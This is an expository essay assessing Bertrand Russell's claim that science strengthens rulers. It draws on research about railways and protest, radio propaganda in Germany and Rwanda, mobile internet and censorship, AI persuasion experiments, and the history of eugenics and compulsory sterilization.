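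Railway planners might have avoided places with active movements, which would distort a simple comparison. Melander therefore used each municipality's distance from routes proposed in the 1840s and 1850s. These routes help predict where the railways went, but probably had no other connection with politics decades later. He estimates that doubling a municipality's distance from the railway made it 9 percentage points less likely to have a local movement, compared with an average of 51 per cent.

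Movements were more common where more passengers arrived, but the amount of freight made no difference. This suggests that travellers spread the movements, and that local economic growth was not the main explanation. The Economic History Society's research summary, *Trains of thought*, gives the example of August Palm, a social democrat who relied heavily on trains for his speaking tours. Still, Melander calculates that better railway access accounts for only about 11 per cent of the movements' spread to new places.

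García-Jimeno and colleagues found a similar effect in the United States. In 1873 and 1874, nearly 150,000 women in 29 states protested to close saloons and liquor shops. Women could vote only in Wyoming and Utah, so protest was almost the only political power most of them had. The researchers used railway accidents, which interrupted connections between towns for reasons unrelated to the protests, to separate the effect of railways from other things neighbouring towns had in common.

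While the movement was spreading fastest, one more protest in a neighbouring town linked by rail increased the chance of a protest within ten days sixfold. The telegraph added to the effect. After a protest nearby, towns with both a rail link and a telegraph were 10 percentage points more likely to hold their own within two weeks than towns with only one. Local newspapers carried much of the information.

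However, the women were opposing local saloon keepers, not a government that could send troops on the same railways. The study shows that railways and telegraphs helped people without votes to organize, but it has no data on how many saloons the women closed. Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei's *Liberation Technology* (2020) found a similar effect with mobile phones in Africa, where better coverage led to more protests during economic downturns.

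*The train wrecks of modernization* examines a harder case for protesters, because their opponent is the state itself. It counts demands for autonomy or independence, separatist civil wars and successful secessions in the ethnic minority regions of continental Europe between 1816 and 1945. In an average year, about 1.1 per cent of these regions experienced at least one such event. A region's first railway raised the yearly chance by about 1.5 percentage points, mainly in poorer and weaker states and among large minorities.

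Separatism became less likely where railways shortened the journey to the capital and more likely where they shortened journeys within the region. This finding relies on stronger assumptions than the study's main result, but it makes sense of the conflicting evidence. A line to the capital helps a government send inspectors and soldiers, while local lines help people meet one another. The evidence that railways encouraged people to demand independence or fight for it is clearer than the evidence that railways helped them win it.

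Russell describes only control from the centre. He knows that the railway worker belongs to a union, but he treats the union as another body that tells the worker what to do and does not ask whether it gives the worker any power over the directors. Joining a union may make a worker both more organized and more powerful. So inventions that help central control do not always increase the rulers' share of power, and Russell's second premise is too general if it means that they do.

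### Who gains from machinery

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson reach a related conclusion about wealth in *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that new technology does not automatically benefit most people. Those with power choose which technologies to develop, often in their own interest, and the gains spread widely only if other groups are strong enough to demand a share. Like Huxley, they think inventors could have developed machines in other directions.

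Acemoglu and Johnson agree with Russell that early industrialization in Britain did little for workers' standard of living and that conditions later improved, but they explain the improvement differently. Russell associates it with the years when Britain had no serious industrial rivals, and thinks that foreign competition ended it. Acemoglu and Johnson give much of the credit to trade unions and the extension of the vote, along with new industries that needed more workers. They think technology might again benefit most people if workers and voters had enough power, even in a world of competing nations.

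Institutions help determine who gains from technology, but technology can also change institutions. In Sweden, railways helped change them by aiding the movements that campaigned for the vote. Russell would agree that institutions matter, since he limits his argument to those of his own time. But he doubted that voters could restrain the people who controlled industry and armaments, because he thought those people could also control the schools and the press.

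## Propaganda and the outward forms of democracy

Russell thought inventions had made it easier to direct people's opinions, as well as their actions, from a centre. This was his second reason for believing that science mostly strengthens those who already hold power. He expected Western countries to keep holding elections, but thought their rulers could usually "secure a subservient democracy".

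### The cost of a newspaper

Russell starts with printing, where modern presses and advertising had made it much cheaper to produce one newspaper with a large circulation than many with small ones. Suppose it costs £1,000 a day to gather the news and set it in type, and another penny to print each copy, with 100 pence to the pound. Twenty papers that each sell 50,000 copies together cost £30,000 a day, or 3p a copy. One paper that sells a million copies costs £11,000, or 1.1p a copy, so it can undercut the others. Readers all over the country then get the same news, and although they can disagree with an editorial, they are unlikely to notice that their paper has left out a fact.

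Some of the labour that machines save also goes into persuasion. Russell counted advertising, the cinema, the press, education, politics and religion as forms of propaganda. Regular broadcasting had begun in Britain only in late 1922, and he thought it would become very powerful once people were satisfied that it was not propaganda.

The arguments about newspapers and railways both depend on the high cost of equipment. If Russell is right, a cheap way to publish should weaken the rulers' control over opinion, much as contraception weakened their control over family size.

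### Russell's lecture of 1922

Russell gave a fuller account of propaganda in *Free Thought and Official Propaganda* (1922), a lecture he delivered in London two years before *Icarus*. He says thought is free when people can argue for any belief and nobody gains or loses money or legal rights by holding it. He considers laws against opinions the smallest obstacle to this freedom and discusses three others at length: education, propaganda and economic pressure.

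Russell complains that state schools give children information without teaching them to judge it. German textbooks said the Prussian general Blücher rescued a nearly beaten Wellington at Waterloo, while English ones said Blücher made very little difference. New York State had recently refused teaching certificates to anyone who had advocated a different form of government. Russell says this left the schools with hypocrites and fools, because any sensible person could think of some improvement to the government.

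Russell is less troubled than many critics by propaganda's appeals to emotion, since he thinks a clever man can find a rational argument for any position that has a chance of success. He objects mainly to the advantage that propaganda gives to the rich and powerful. He imagines a law that allows each side to use only statements that a committee of eminent logicians considers relevant and valid. If two parties had equally good cases, but one had a million pounds to spend and the other a hundred thousand, the richer party would still win because more people would hear its arguments. Russell thinks a government has enough of this advantage to defeat its opponents unless its case is exceptionally bad.

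Economic pressure discourages people from dissenting. As large trusts take over an industry, a worker with unpopular opinions has fewer employers to choose from, and those employers can share a blacklist. Russell says it makes no difference to a man's liberty whether his only possible employer is the state or a trust. The law may still allow him to speak, but that helps him little if he would lose his livelihood for it.

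Russell adds that democracy gives rulers more reason to spread false beliefs, because a ruler who needs votes has to care what voters think. Mass schooling makes these beliefs easier to spread by teaching everyone to read.

Russell's remedy is to teach children how to read a newspaper. A teacher would choose an old political quarrel and read out what the papers on each side had said about it, followed by an impartial account. Pupils would learn to work out from a biased report what had probably happened. Russell also wants employers to consider only whether a person can do the job. But by his own account, the state runs the schools and does not want people to think for themselves. He can only appeal to "an enlightened public opinion", which he says must come from the efforts of people who want it. In 1922 he expected progress to come from improving intelligence, since nobody knew how to teach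 virtue, but in *Icarus* he insists that kindliness matters just as much.

In his example of the two parties, Russell assumes that the side people hear most will persuade them. He leaves out what listeners already believe and whether they trust the speaker, and both turned out to matter when radio spread.

### Radio in Germany and Rwanda

Radio's effects are easier to study than those of newspapers because people could listen only where the signal reached them. Control of Germany's stations also changed suddenly, so *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) could compare radio's effects under opposing governments.

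While Germany was still a democracy, the Weimar government introduced pro-government political news on the radio. Support for the Nazis then grew more slowly in areas with access to radio. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and the stations began broadcasting for him. In the campaign for the last competitive election, that March, radio helped the Nazis instead. It later helped them recruit party members and encouraged people to denounce Jews to the authorities.

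The reversal supports Russell's view that publicity helps whoever controls it. But it also shows that those in control may be defending a democracy, and that their advantage may be too small to save them, since the Weimar government had the radio and still lost. Even with the radio and widespread violence against their opponents, the Nazis won only 43.9 per cent of the vote in March 1933.

Adena and colleagues also found that antisemitic broadcasts worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism, and had the opposite effect where antisemitism had historically been low. Russell's richer party would therefore gain little by spending its million pounds on people who strongly disagreed with it, and might even lose some of them.

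In Rwanda in 1994, members of the Hutu majority killed at least 500,000 people from the Tutsi minority in about three months. A radio station called RTLM, which Hutu extremists had set up the year before, called for the extermination of the Tutsi. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) estimated how much of the violence the station caused. Rwanda is very hilly, so some villages could receive the station while similar villages nearby could not. He calculated each village's coverage and compared it with the number of residents later prosecuted for taking part in the genocide.

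Participation was 12 to 13 per cent higher where coverage was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between villages. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 participants, or 10 per cent of the total, to the station. Coverage by another station, which did not call for genocide, had no such effect, so the result does not seem to come from some other advantage of good reception.

The station had a larger effect on organized militias than on other civilians. By his estimates, it led about 22,000 people to join in militia violence, out of 77,000 prosecuted for it. Only about 6,000 of these joined because their own village could receive the station. The other 16,000 joined because neighbouring villages could, probably after local leaders who had listened to it went out to recruit people in person. This differs from Russell's picture of a central authority shaping each person's opinion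 directly.

Trust also mattered, as listeners regarded RTLM as a credible news source and were suspicious of the government-owned Radio Rwanda. On the morning after the president's assassination, Radio Rwanda apparently played classical music while RTLM reported what was happening. Russell's remark that broadcasting would be most powerful when people did not think of it as propaganda fits this case well. There is some evidence that the broadcasts had more effect where fewer people could read, which gives some support to his hopes for education, but not to his view that schooling makes people easier to mislead.

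The political scientist Scott Straus has argued that such messages matter only within a wider context of violence. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011), a comment on an early draft of Yanagizawa-Drott's work, argues that comparing villages cannot disprove this. Every village was in a country where the government and the army supported the killing. The estimate shows what the station added in those conditions, not that a radio station could start a genocide by itself.

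### The forecast for the next fifty years

In *Icarus* (1924), Russell predicts that governments will grow more powerful over "the next fifty years or so" and will tend to suit the men who control armaments and raw materials.

Governments did more by then. In Britain, for example, public spending had risen from roughly a quarter of national income to more than two-fifths. Much of the increase paid for pensions, health care and schools, so public spending is a poor measure of how far a government can oppress people.

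The political scientist Samuel Huntington counted democracies in *The Third Wave* (1991), including only countries with more than a million people.

| Year | Democracies | Countries counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 29 | 64 | 45% |
| 1942 | 12 | 61 | 20% |
| 1962 | 36 | 111 | 32% |
| 1973 | 30 | 122 | 25% |
| 1990 | 58 | 129 | 45% |

Russell's pessimism looks justified for the first twenty years. At the end of his fifty years there were about as many democracies as at the start, but they were a much smaller share of the world's countries. That comparison somewhat overstates the decline, because many of the additional countries had been colonies in 1922, when Huntington did not count them and most of their people had no say in their government. Huntington's 1922 figure also counts as democracies countries such as France, where women could not vote.

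Events after 1945 fit part of Russell's forecast in a way he did not expect. The Soviet army installed communist governments in much of Eastern Europe, while West Germany and Japan became democracies under occupying armies that wanted real elections. In each case, the government suited the people who controlled the armaments.

Russell's claim that Western democracies would be subservient has held up less well. Labour won Britain's 1945 election by a landslide, although pro-Conservative newspapers outsold pro-Labour ones. Harry Truman won the 1948 American presidential election, although most newspapers that endorsed a candidate endorsed his opponent. Russell could reply that he said "usually", or that neither result threatened the people who really held power. The second reply is hard to believe about Britain, because the Labour government nationalised the coal mines and railways, compensating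 their owners, and Russell had named coal as one of the bases of national power.

Mexico fits his description much better. It held presidential elections on schedule, and the same party, under several names, won all of them from 1929 until it lost in 2000. From 1935 a state company controlled the supply of newsprint, so the government could pressure a newspaper without formally banning it.

Democracy spread widely after the mid-1970s, first in southern Europe and Latin America and then, after 1989, in the former communist countries. Some of that gain has since been lost. In its *Democracy Report 2025*, the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that rates political systems, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024. It classed 56 of the autocracies as electoral, meaning they hold multiparty elections that fall well short of being free and fair. These regimes are the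 closest modern equivalent of Russell's outward forms of democracy. V-Dem also found that freedom of expression was worsening in 44 countries.

Such repression suggests that modern publicity does not favour rulers as automatically as Russell thought. A government that could rely on its larger share of the press would have little need to censor the rest or jail reporters.

### Mobile internet and censorship

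The internet made publishing much cheaper. Someone who owns a phone but no press or transmitter can post a video that millions of people may watch.

*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2019) reports that the spread of mobile internet has weakened governments' hold on opinion in many countries. Third-generation (3G) networks were the first that let people browse the web freely and watch videos on their phones. The researchers used surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. Because 3G arrived in different regions at different times, they could compare changes in opinion in regions that gained coverage with changes elsewhere over the same period. As a further check, they used regional differences in lightning, which damages equipment and so delays network construction for reasons unrelated to politics.

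In an average region, 39 per cent of people gained access to 3G over the decade. This reduced confidence in the national government by about 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 per cent. It did not reduce confidence in the local police, whose work people can see for themselves. The older 2G networks, which carried little more than calls and texts, did not reduce approval of the government either.

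People seem to have learned about real misconduct through 3G mobile internet. When corruption came to light, including through the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies, people's opinion of their government's honesty fell more in regions with 3G. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G increased approval of the government.

However, approval fell only where the government did not censor the internet. Among those countries, it fell more where the government controlled newspapers and television. Cheap publishing can therefore make up for a controlled press, but only if the rulers do not interfere with the new medium. They often can interfere, since phone signals pass through masts and cables that a state can regulate.

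Chinese censorship also benefits from a lack of curiosity. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), by the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang, reports an experiment that gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Nearly half the students did not use it, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites. Some students also received temporary encouragement, including prize quizzes about stories on those sites. They kept reading the sites after the encouragement ended, and their knowledge and political attitudes changed substantially. This result supports Russell's belief that the habit of looking for evidence can be taught, but a government that benefits from censorship is unlikely to teach it.

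Politics does not necessarily become better informed when governments lose control of publicity, either. Guriev and colleagues also studied 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European democracies. The spread of 3G in an average region reduced the governing party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points, and raised the share of right-wing populists by 4.6 points and of left-wing populists by 3.6. Other opposition parties gained nothing. Governing parties lost votes even when they were populist. The researchers could not measure how much false information contributed, though they describe how supporters of Jair Bolsonaro spread false stories on WhatsApp before he won Brazil's presidency in 2018.

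Voters in these elections turned against whoever was in office, which is hard to reconcile with a subservient democracy. But some of the parties that gained had rich backers, and social media companies also have power over what people see. The study shows that governments lost some influence over voters, but it does not show that ordinary people gained that influence.

### AI as a persuader

Russell thought machines had increased propaganda by freeing people to produce it. Conversational AI can now do much of that work itself. Someone can use a single system to argue with thousands of people at once and give each a different answer, which was impossible with a newspaper or a broadcast.

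Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether AI could persuade people better than skilled humans. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also funded the study. British volunteers rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, then discussed it by text message for about 14 minutes with either an AI system or a person, without being told which. Afterwards they rated the policy again. The researchers compared the changes in these ratings with those of volunteers who had chatted to an AI about something unrelated to politics.

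The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours on research, and the best of them could win £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
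| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI changed opinions by about 13 points. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against it and see what it would have written in their place, but AI still led them by about 4 points. The lead disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write messages as short as the debaters' and wait as long to send them. Its normal replies were about 294 words long and arrived almost immediately, while the debaters' were 54 words long and took a minute and a half.

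The most likely explanation is the amount of information in the conversation. AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. People were also very poor at noticing false claims. This is similar to Russell's point that whichever of the two parties could spread more arguments would win without having a better case.

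*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg and others, 2025), an earlier set of experiments, also found that information was what persuaded people. Nearly 77,000 people discussed 707 political issues with 19 AI models. Additional training for persuasion made the models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Using a larger model or tailoring arguments to each person mattered less. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

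These effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their volunteers again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. AI had also been much better than the fundraisers at getting people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity, but four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

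It is uncertain how much of this would change votes. The volunteers were paid to take part, whereas most voters would not spend 14 minutes reading a stranger's arguments about policy. Voters may also care more about their party than about any one policy. A study of voters themselves, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), found smaller effects in the United States. Before the 2024 presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, but the researchers recorded only what people said and did not observe how they voted. Research on political advertising also gives reason for caution. In 59 experiments, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck found that its effects were small whatever the message and whoever sent or received it.

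An effect of 1.9 points after several months could still matter in a close election if a campaign reached enough people. The effect might grow if people talked to the same system every day, though nobody has tested this. Opposing campaigns could also use AI, and their efforts might partly cancel each other out. Small charities and local groups could benefit from AI too, since they cannot afford professional persuaders.

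Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone could use the same systems, influence could be concentrated in the companies that supply them, because those companies can decide which positions their models argue for. The economics resemble those of Russell's newspaper, since training a leading model costs a great deal and each further conversation costs little. If that leaves only a few suppliers, their owners could have the influence over opinion that Russell feared from press owners. Models that anyone can download and run make this less likely, provided they remain nearly as persuasive as the best ones.

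## Shaping character by breeding, drugs and psychology

In the fourth part of *Icarus*, Russell considers whether rulers might one day choose what people want in the first place, whereas a newspaper or a chatbot has to influence adults who already want things. He expected the anthropological sciences, his name for all studies of human beings, to have far greater effects than anyone in 1924 could imagine. He calls his examples possibilities, not prophecies. Several are jokes, but they lead to the book's most far-reaching claim.

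### Sterilization and the average official

Eugenics was the attempt to improve a population by influencing who had children. The historian Stephen Heathorn describes why it appealed to so many people in Britain in *Explaining Russell's Eugenic Discourse in the 1920s*. The poor were having more children than the rich, and the army had found most working-class volunteers for the Boer War unfit to serve. Conservatives blamed heredity, but many socialists were worried too. Fabians supported a tax allowance for children that mainly helped the middle and upper classes, since few other people paid much income tax. Many progressives also supported a law that let institutions hold people indefinitely once two doctors had certified them as "feeble-minded". Geneticists disagreed about eugenics, according to *Eugenics and the Genetics Society*, which takes Haldane as one of its cases.

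Russell assumes that governments will gain the right to sterilize people they consider undesirable as parents. At first they will use it to reduce "imbecility", which he calls a most desirable object. In time, officials will probably treat opposition to the government as proof of imbecility and sterilize rebels of all kinds. They will gradually add epileptics, people with tuberculosis and alcoholics, and will eventually tend to include everyone who fails the usual school examinations. Russell thinks this would raise average intelligence, perhaps greatly, but would probably reduce exceptional talent. His example is Dickens, whose father, the model for the feckless Mr Micawber, would hardly have been considered a desirable parent.

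A more ambitious government might try to breed the kinds of people it wanted, with one man fathering a great many children by different women. Russell says scientists who imagine such a scheme assume that people like themselves would run it. He thinks campaigners for women's votes made the same mistake when they expected women voters to resemble ardent feminists, as did socialists who expected idealists to administer a socialist state. Once a reform succeeds, average citizens take it over. Eugenics would therefore produce "the type desired by the average official", and prime ministers and bishops might father half the next generation. Russell suspects the officials would breed people who were convenient to rulers and had no initiative.

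This point holds even if officials aren't wicked. The people who campaign for a new power usually care about it more than most, and have thought harder about how it should be used. Those who later exercise it got their jobs in other ways and have other concerns, such as keeping order and saving money.

### Psychologists and glands

Russell says that American advertisers already employed eminent psychologists to teach them to produce irrational belief. He may have been thinking of John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism, who had joined a New York advertising agency after losing his university post in 1920. Russell expected such psychologists to become useful in persuading voters that governments were wise and good. He also doubted the intelligence tests psychologists had given American recruits during the war. He thought the tests could measure only average ability, and would class many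 artists and some first-rate mathematicians as morons.

His most extreme case concerns the ductless glands, such as the thyroid, which release hormones directly into the blood. Since the 1890s, doctors had treated thyroid deficiency with gland extract, which could make slow, apathetic patients lively again. Russell reasoned that if glands caused most differences in emotional disposition, injections could make people bad-tempered or timid, and strongly or weakly sexed. In an oligarchy, the state could give the children of the powerful a disposition to command and the children of workers a disposition to obey. Even the most eloquent socialist speaker could not overcome the effects of the injections. Russell saw only one difficulty, which was keeping people submissive at home and ferocious towards foreign enemies, and he was sure that official science could manage it.

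Russell adds that his argument would hold even if the theory about glands proved wrong. It assumes only that physiologists will eventually find some way to control emotion, which he thinks can scarcely be doubted. Elementary schools would then use injections or diet instead of punishment or moral teaching to produce the desired disposition.

### What happens to the first premise

Russell's first premise is that science leaves people's desires as they are. If a government could do what he describes, that premise would still hold for the rulers but not for the people they governed. The rulers could then also satisfy a desire to decide what everyone else wanted.

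That change makes the argument more alarming. Swedish campaigners for the vote gained from railways because they already wanted to change how the country was run. A population that had lost such wishes would not use trains, contraceptives, cheap printing or any other invention to resist.

The change also creates a problem for Russell's definition of an evil purpose, which is one that leaves the world with less of what people agree is good. Suppose a government injects every child with a substance that makes them value obedience above everything else. Once they have grown up, everyone agrees that obedience is good, so the government's purposes don't count as evil under Russell's definition. To condemn the government, Russell has to rely on what people thought before the injections, or on a standard that does not depend on agreement. *Icarus* does not discuss the problem, but several later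 books do.

### Race, and Russell's support for sterilization

Russell's views on population were partly racist. In *Icarus*, he divides humanity into white races and "uncivilized" ones, and says that white science keeps down the death rate of the second group. He fears that European governments will hire soldiers from more prolific races, who will mutiny and probably exterminate the whites. He hopes that a world government would prevent this by limiting births among other races. Here he commits the fallacy he finds in the eugenists, because he assumes that officials would use their power over African and Asian births as he would wish, even though he does not trust them to decide which Europeans should have children.

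*Marriage and Morals* (1929) originally said that it seemed fair on the whole to regard Black people as "on the average inferior to white men". Later printings said instead that there was no sound reason to think so, but kept the rest of the sentence, which says that their extermination would be undesirable because work in the tropics required them. Russell later told a correspondent that he had never thought Black people inherently inferior and had been referring to the effects of environment. In the same chapter, he rejects claims of racial superiority among Europeans as bad science, finds no reason to rank Asians below Europeans, and mocks the "Nordic propaganda" behind America's immigration laws.

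Russell's explanation is hard to reconcile with *The Scientific Outlook* (1931). There he expects a future society to employ Black workers for the less pleasant jobs wherever possible, and suggests that inequality may be hereditary only between races. In his preface to a modern edition, the philosopher David Papineau takes two such remarks to mean that Russell thought Black people inherently less intelligent. Both remarks were still in the 1949 text.

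In *Marriage and Morals* Russell also supported compulsory sterilization for people whom experts classed as mentally deficient. He wanted to limit it to this group, and objected to an Idaho law that also covered "moral degenerates" because it would have justified sterilizing Socrates. His biographer Ray Monk was appalled by the proposal and attributed it to Russell's unhappy second marriage and lifelong fear of insanity. Heathorn replies that Russell had been interested in eugenics since the 1890s, when he and his first wife decided not to have children after his family warned them about mental illness among their ancestors. Heathorn argues that the position was common among progressives and followed from Russell's fear of growing state power.

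Heathorn better explains where the opinion came from, but the explanation does not excuse it. Five years earlier, Russell had described how officials would extend the diagnosis of imbecility to their opponents. According to Monk, Russell knew the measure might be misused but thought the benefit outweighed the danger. Russell's chapter on eugenics even ends by repeating the amplification argument, warning that a hateful world will become more horrible as it becomes more scientific.

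### A government of experts

*The Scientific Outlook* expands the few pages on eugenics and glands in *Icarus* into a description of a whole society. Scientific experts gradually take control of a world government as its official rulers become lazy. The experts may keep elections and let politicians imagine they are in charge. Scientists now hold power themselves, rather than serving other people's purposes as they do in *Icarus*.

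The experts provide two kinds of education. Ordinary children learn to be docile, punctual and contented, with the help of biochemistry and psychology, and get most of their lessons from the cinema or radio. Future rulers study science, argue with their teachers and roll naked in the snow. An unusually clever worker's child may join the rulers, but if he remains loyal to his old friends, he is sent to the "lethal chamber" before he can spread revolt.

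In the society Russell imagines, the state chooses about 25 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men as parents and sterilizes everyone else. Each mother has eight or nine children. These figures fit the steady population he assumes, since in a group of 100 women and 100 men, 25 mothers with eight children each would produce the 200 children needed to replace everyone. Each of the five fathers would have 40. Russell thinks that breeding workers for muscle and rulers for intelligence would eventually make them almost different species.

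The rulers fare worse than the workers, who have short hours, endless amusements and no fear of poverty. Officials use hidden microphones to check that the rulers do not grow too fond of one another, since love would compete with devotion to the state. Russell expects people brought up like this to become cruel and to satisfy that cruelty through scientific experiments on human beings. This adds to the argument of *Icarus*, where rulers have bad purposes mainly because they share the human instinct for rivalry. In the later book, the methods meant to produce good rulers make them worse.

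Russell thinks the system must end in bloodshed or in the rediscovery of joy. Then he gives up even that hope, because drugs might make people put up with anything.

A reviewer in The Spectator (1931) thought Russell was preaching a sermon, and objected that no education or eugenic science could yet produce such an elite and that Marxist doctrine firmly opposed a society divided into classes. The reviewer was right about the science, but the doctrine did less to prevent class divisions than he supposed, since senior Soviet officials soon had their own shops, clinics and country houses.

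### Happiness, and who decides what is good

Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* appeared in 1932, a year after *The Scientific Outlook*. Russell commented in 1949 on how much the two books have in common, though he did not claim to have influenced Huxley. Papineau finds no evidence of direct borrowing and points out that the two men moved in overlapping circles.

In the novel, technicians grow embryos in bottles and give those meant for the lower castes less oxygen, to limit their intelligence. Nurses use loud noises and electric shocks to make working-class babies afraid of books and flowers. Children hear moral lessons in their sleep, and adults take a drug called soma whenever they feel unhappy. The technicians condition each caste to like its work. There is only one state, so the rulers have no foreign enemies and no need for the ferocity that Russell thought might be difficult to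 combine with obedience.

Huxley's main addition is that nearly everyone is happy, including most of the upper caste. Russell's experts are joyless and cruel, which makes their society easy to condemn. Huxley's ruler, Mustapha Mond, is courteous and well read, and can honestly say that his subjects get what they want. Huxley therefore has to base his objection on what they have lost, such as art, love, religion and the freedom to be unhappy. Mond himself gave up a promising career in physics, and he now suppresses research because new discoveries would threaten stability. A government that has found a reliable way to control desires may therefore want less science, a possibility that Russell's argument does not allow for.

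C. S. Lewis, a literary scholar and Christian writer, took up the question of standards in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). Rubin's essay in The New Atlantis counts him among the critics of scientific progress whom Haldane influenced. Lewis argues that humanity's so-called power over nature is the power of some people over others, with nature as the instrument. Anyone who can pay may use an aeroplane or a radio, but the owners can refuse to sell, and other people can use both as weapons.

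Lewis adds that each generation has power over the next. Contraception lets the living decide who will exist, and selective breeding would let them decide what those people are like. Russell had treated contraception as a victory for individuals over their governments, but he was thinking only of people already alive. Lewis says that if one generation could shape its descendants completely, all later generations would be weaker than that generation, even if they inherited better machines.

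Lewis calls the people who would do the shaping the Conditioners. He thinks they could not appeal to traditional morality, because they would regard it as one more product they could manufacture. They would be guided only by their own impulses. Because those impulses come from heredity, digestion and the weather, the Conditioners' conquest of human nature would put humanity back under nature's control.

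This identifies the difficulty in Russell's definition of evil, since people who can manufacture agreement cannot use it as a standard. But Lewis goes too far when he says the Conditioners would have only impulses to act on. A person can doubt that morality has any foundation outside human feeling and still care steadily about other people's suffering, as Russell did for much of his life. Real officials would also more likely be Russell's average officials, with conventional values and too much confidence in them, than philosophers who had rejected all values.

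In *The Impact of Science on Society*, Russell (1953) imagines a dictatorship that shapes character from early childhood with "diet, injections, and injunctions". Serious criticism of the government would become psychologically impossible. People would be miserable but believe themselves happy because the government told them so. This lets him answer the problem about agreement by saying that people are wrong about their own condition. This answer applies to a government that deceives miserable people, but not to Mond's, whose subjects really enjoy themselves.

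The new book repeats the breeding scheme with slightly different figures. But the rulers now want soldiers, and the workers have long hours and little to eat. Russell says a revolt would be as unthinkable as sheep organizing against people who eat mutton. He believed the Nazis would have created such a system if they had won the war.

Russell also gives a reason to expect such governments to fail. Hitler drove out Jewish physicists who might have helped him win, and Stalin forced biologists to accept the false theories of Trofim Lysenko, which Russell expected to reduce the grain harvest. Russell concludes that dictatorships will fall behind free countries in science and lose to them in war, unless one dictatorship rules the whole world. He was too confident about the timing. He predicted that Soviet military technology would be markedly inferior within 15 years, but the Soviet Union launched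 the first satellite in 1957. Stalin had ruined his geneticists but largely left his nuclear physicists alone. A dictator can apparently control most people's opinions and still give the people who build his weapons enough freedom to do it.

### Sterilization in practice

Several American states had sterilization laws by 1924. Indiana had passed the first in 1907. Germany and Sweden followed in the 1930s. The table gives historians' usual estimates, and the last column compares each total with the country's population around the middle of the period.

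| Country | Main period | People sterilized | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1907 to the 1970s | Over 60,000 | 0.05% |
| Germany | 1934 to 1945 | About 400,000 | 0.6% |
| Sweden | 1935 to 1975 | About 63,000 | 0.9% |

The Swedish figure includes many women who wanted the operation, and historians disagree about how many others agreed to it only under pressure. Some women had to accept it before they could leave an institution or have an abortion. Even so, an elected government with humane aims ran a large programme for forty years.

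Russell accurately forecast how the categories of people to be sterilized would spread. Germany's law covered epilepsy and severe alcoholism, two of the conditions on his list. The most common ground was "congenital feeble-mindedness", which doctors tested for partly with questions from school lessons, such as who Bismarck was. In 1941 Sweden added an "asocial way of life" to its grounds for sterilization.

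The German law also shows how a reform can change when a different group takes power. In 1932 Prussian health officials drafted a sterilization bill that required the patient's consent. The Nazis adopted the idea the following year and made sterilization compulsory.

American officials were no more careful about diagnosis. The Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilisation law in 1927 in the case of Carrie Buck, a young woman who had become pregnant after a rape. Virginia claimed that she, her mother and her baby were all mentally deficient, but the baby later made the honour roll at school.

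The prediction about rebels has held up less well. None of the three countries routinely sterilized its political opponents. An Oklahoma law for sterilizing habitual criminals exempted political offences and embezzlement. The exemption for embezzlement fits Russell's average official, who could imagine a thief as a bad parent more easily than he could a dishonest bank clerk. The Nazis had no need to sterilize their opponents because they could imprison or kill them.

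Russell also thought that governments would gain the power to sterilize people as superstition declined, but Britain never gave its government this power. In 1931 the House of Commons voted 167 to 89 against considering a bill for voluntary sterilization, which some Labour members attacked as aimed at the working class.

No government has bred people as selectively as Russell's later books describe, but an experiment on foxes suggests that such breeding could affect temperament. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding foxes in Siberia for tameness alone. His colleague Lyudmila Trut reported that they usually let no more than 5 per cent of males and about 20 per cent of females breed, which is very close to the proportions in *The Scientific Outlook*. By the tenth generation, 18 per cent of the pups were eager for human contact, and by the twentieth, 35 per cent were. The animals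 came from fur farms, where breeders may already have made them tamer than wild foxes.

Ten human generations take about 250 years. A government would have to keep the same aim throughout that time and prevent nearly everyone from having children as they chose. Even the Nazi government lasted only twelve years. Russell's 1953 claim that scientific breeding would bring great military advantages within a generation is therefore very hard to believe.

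### Dissent as a mental illness

Russell's prediction that officials would treat opposition as evidence of a defective mind came true in the Soviet Union, though doctors there used confinement and drugs. From the 1960s, psychiatrists in Moscow diagnosed many dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia", an illness that could supposedly exist without hallucinations or other obvious signs. They counted a persistent desire to reform society as a possible symptom. The diagnosis helped the authorities because a court could send someone to a psychiatric hospital without letting them speak at a trial. Estimates of how many people were confined for political reasons are uncertain, but some are as high as 20,000.

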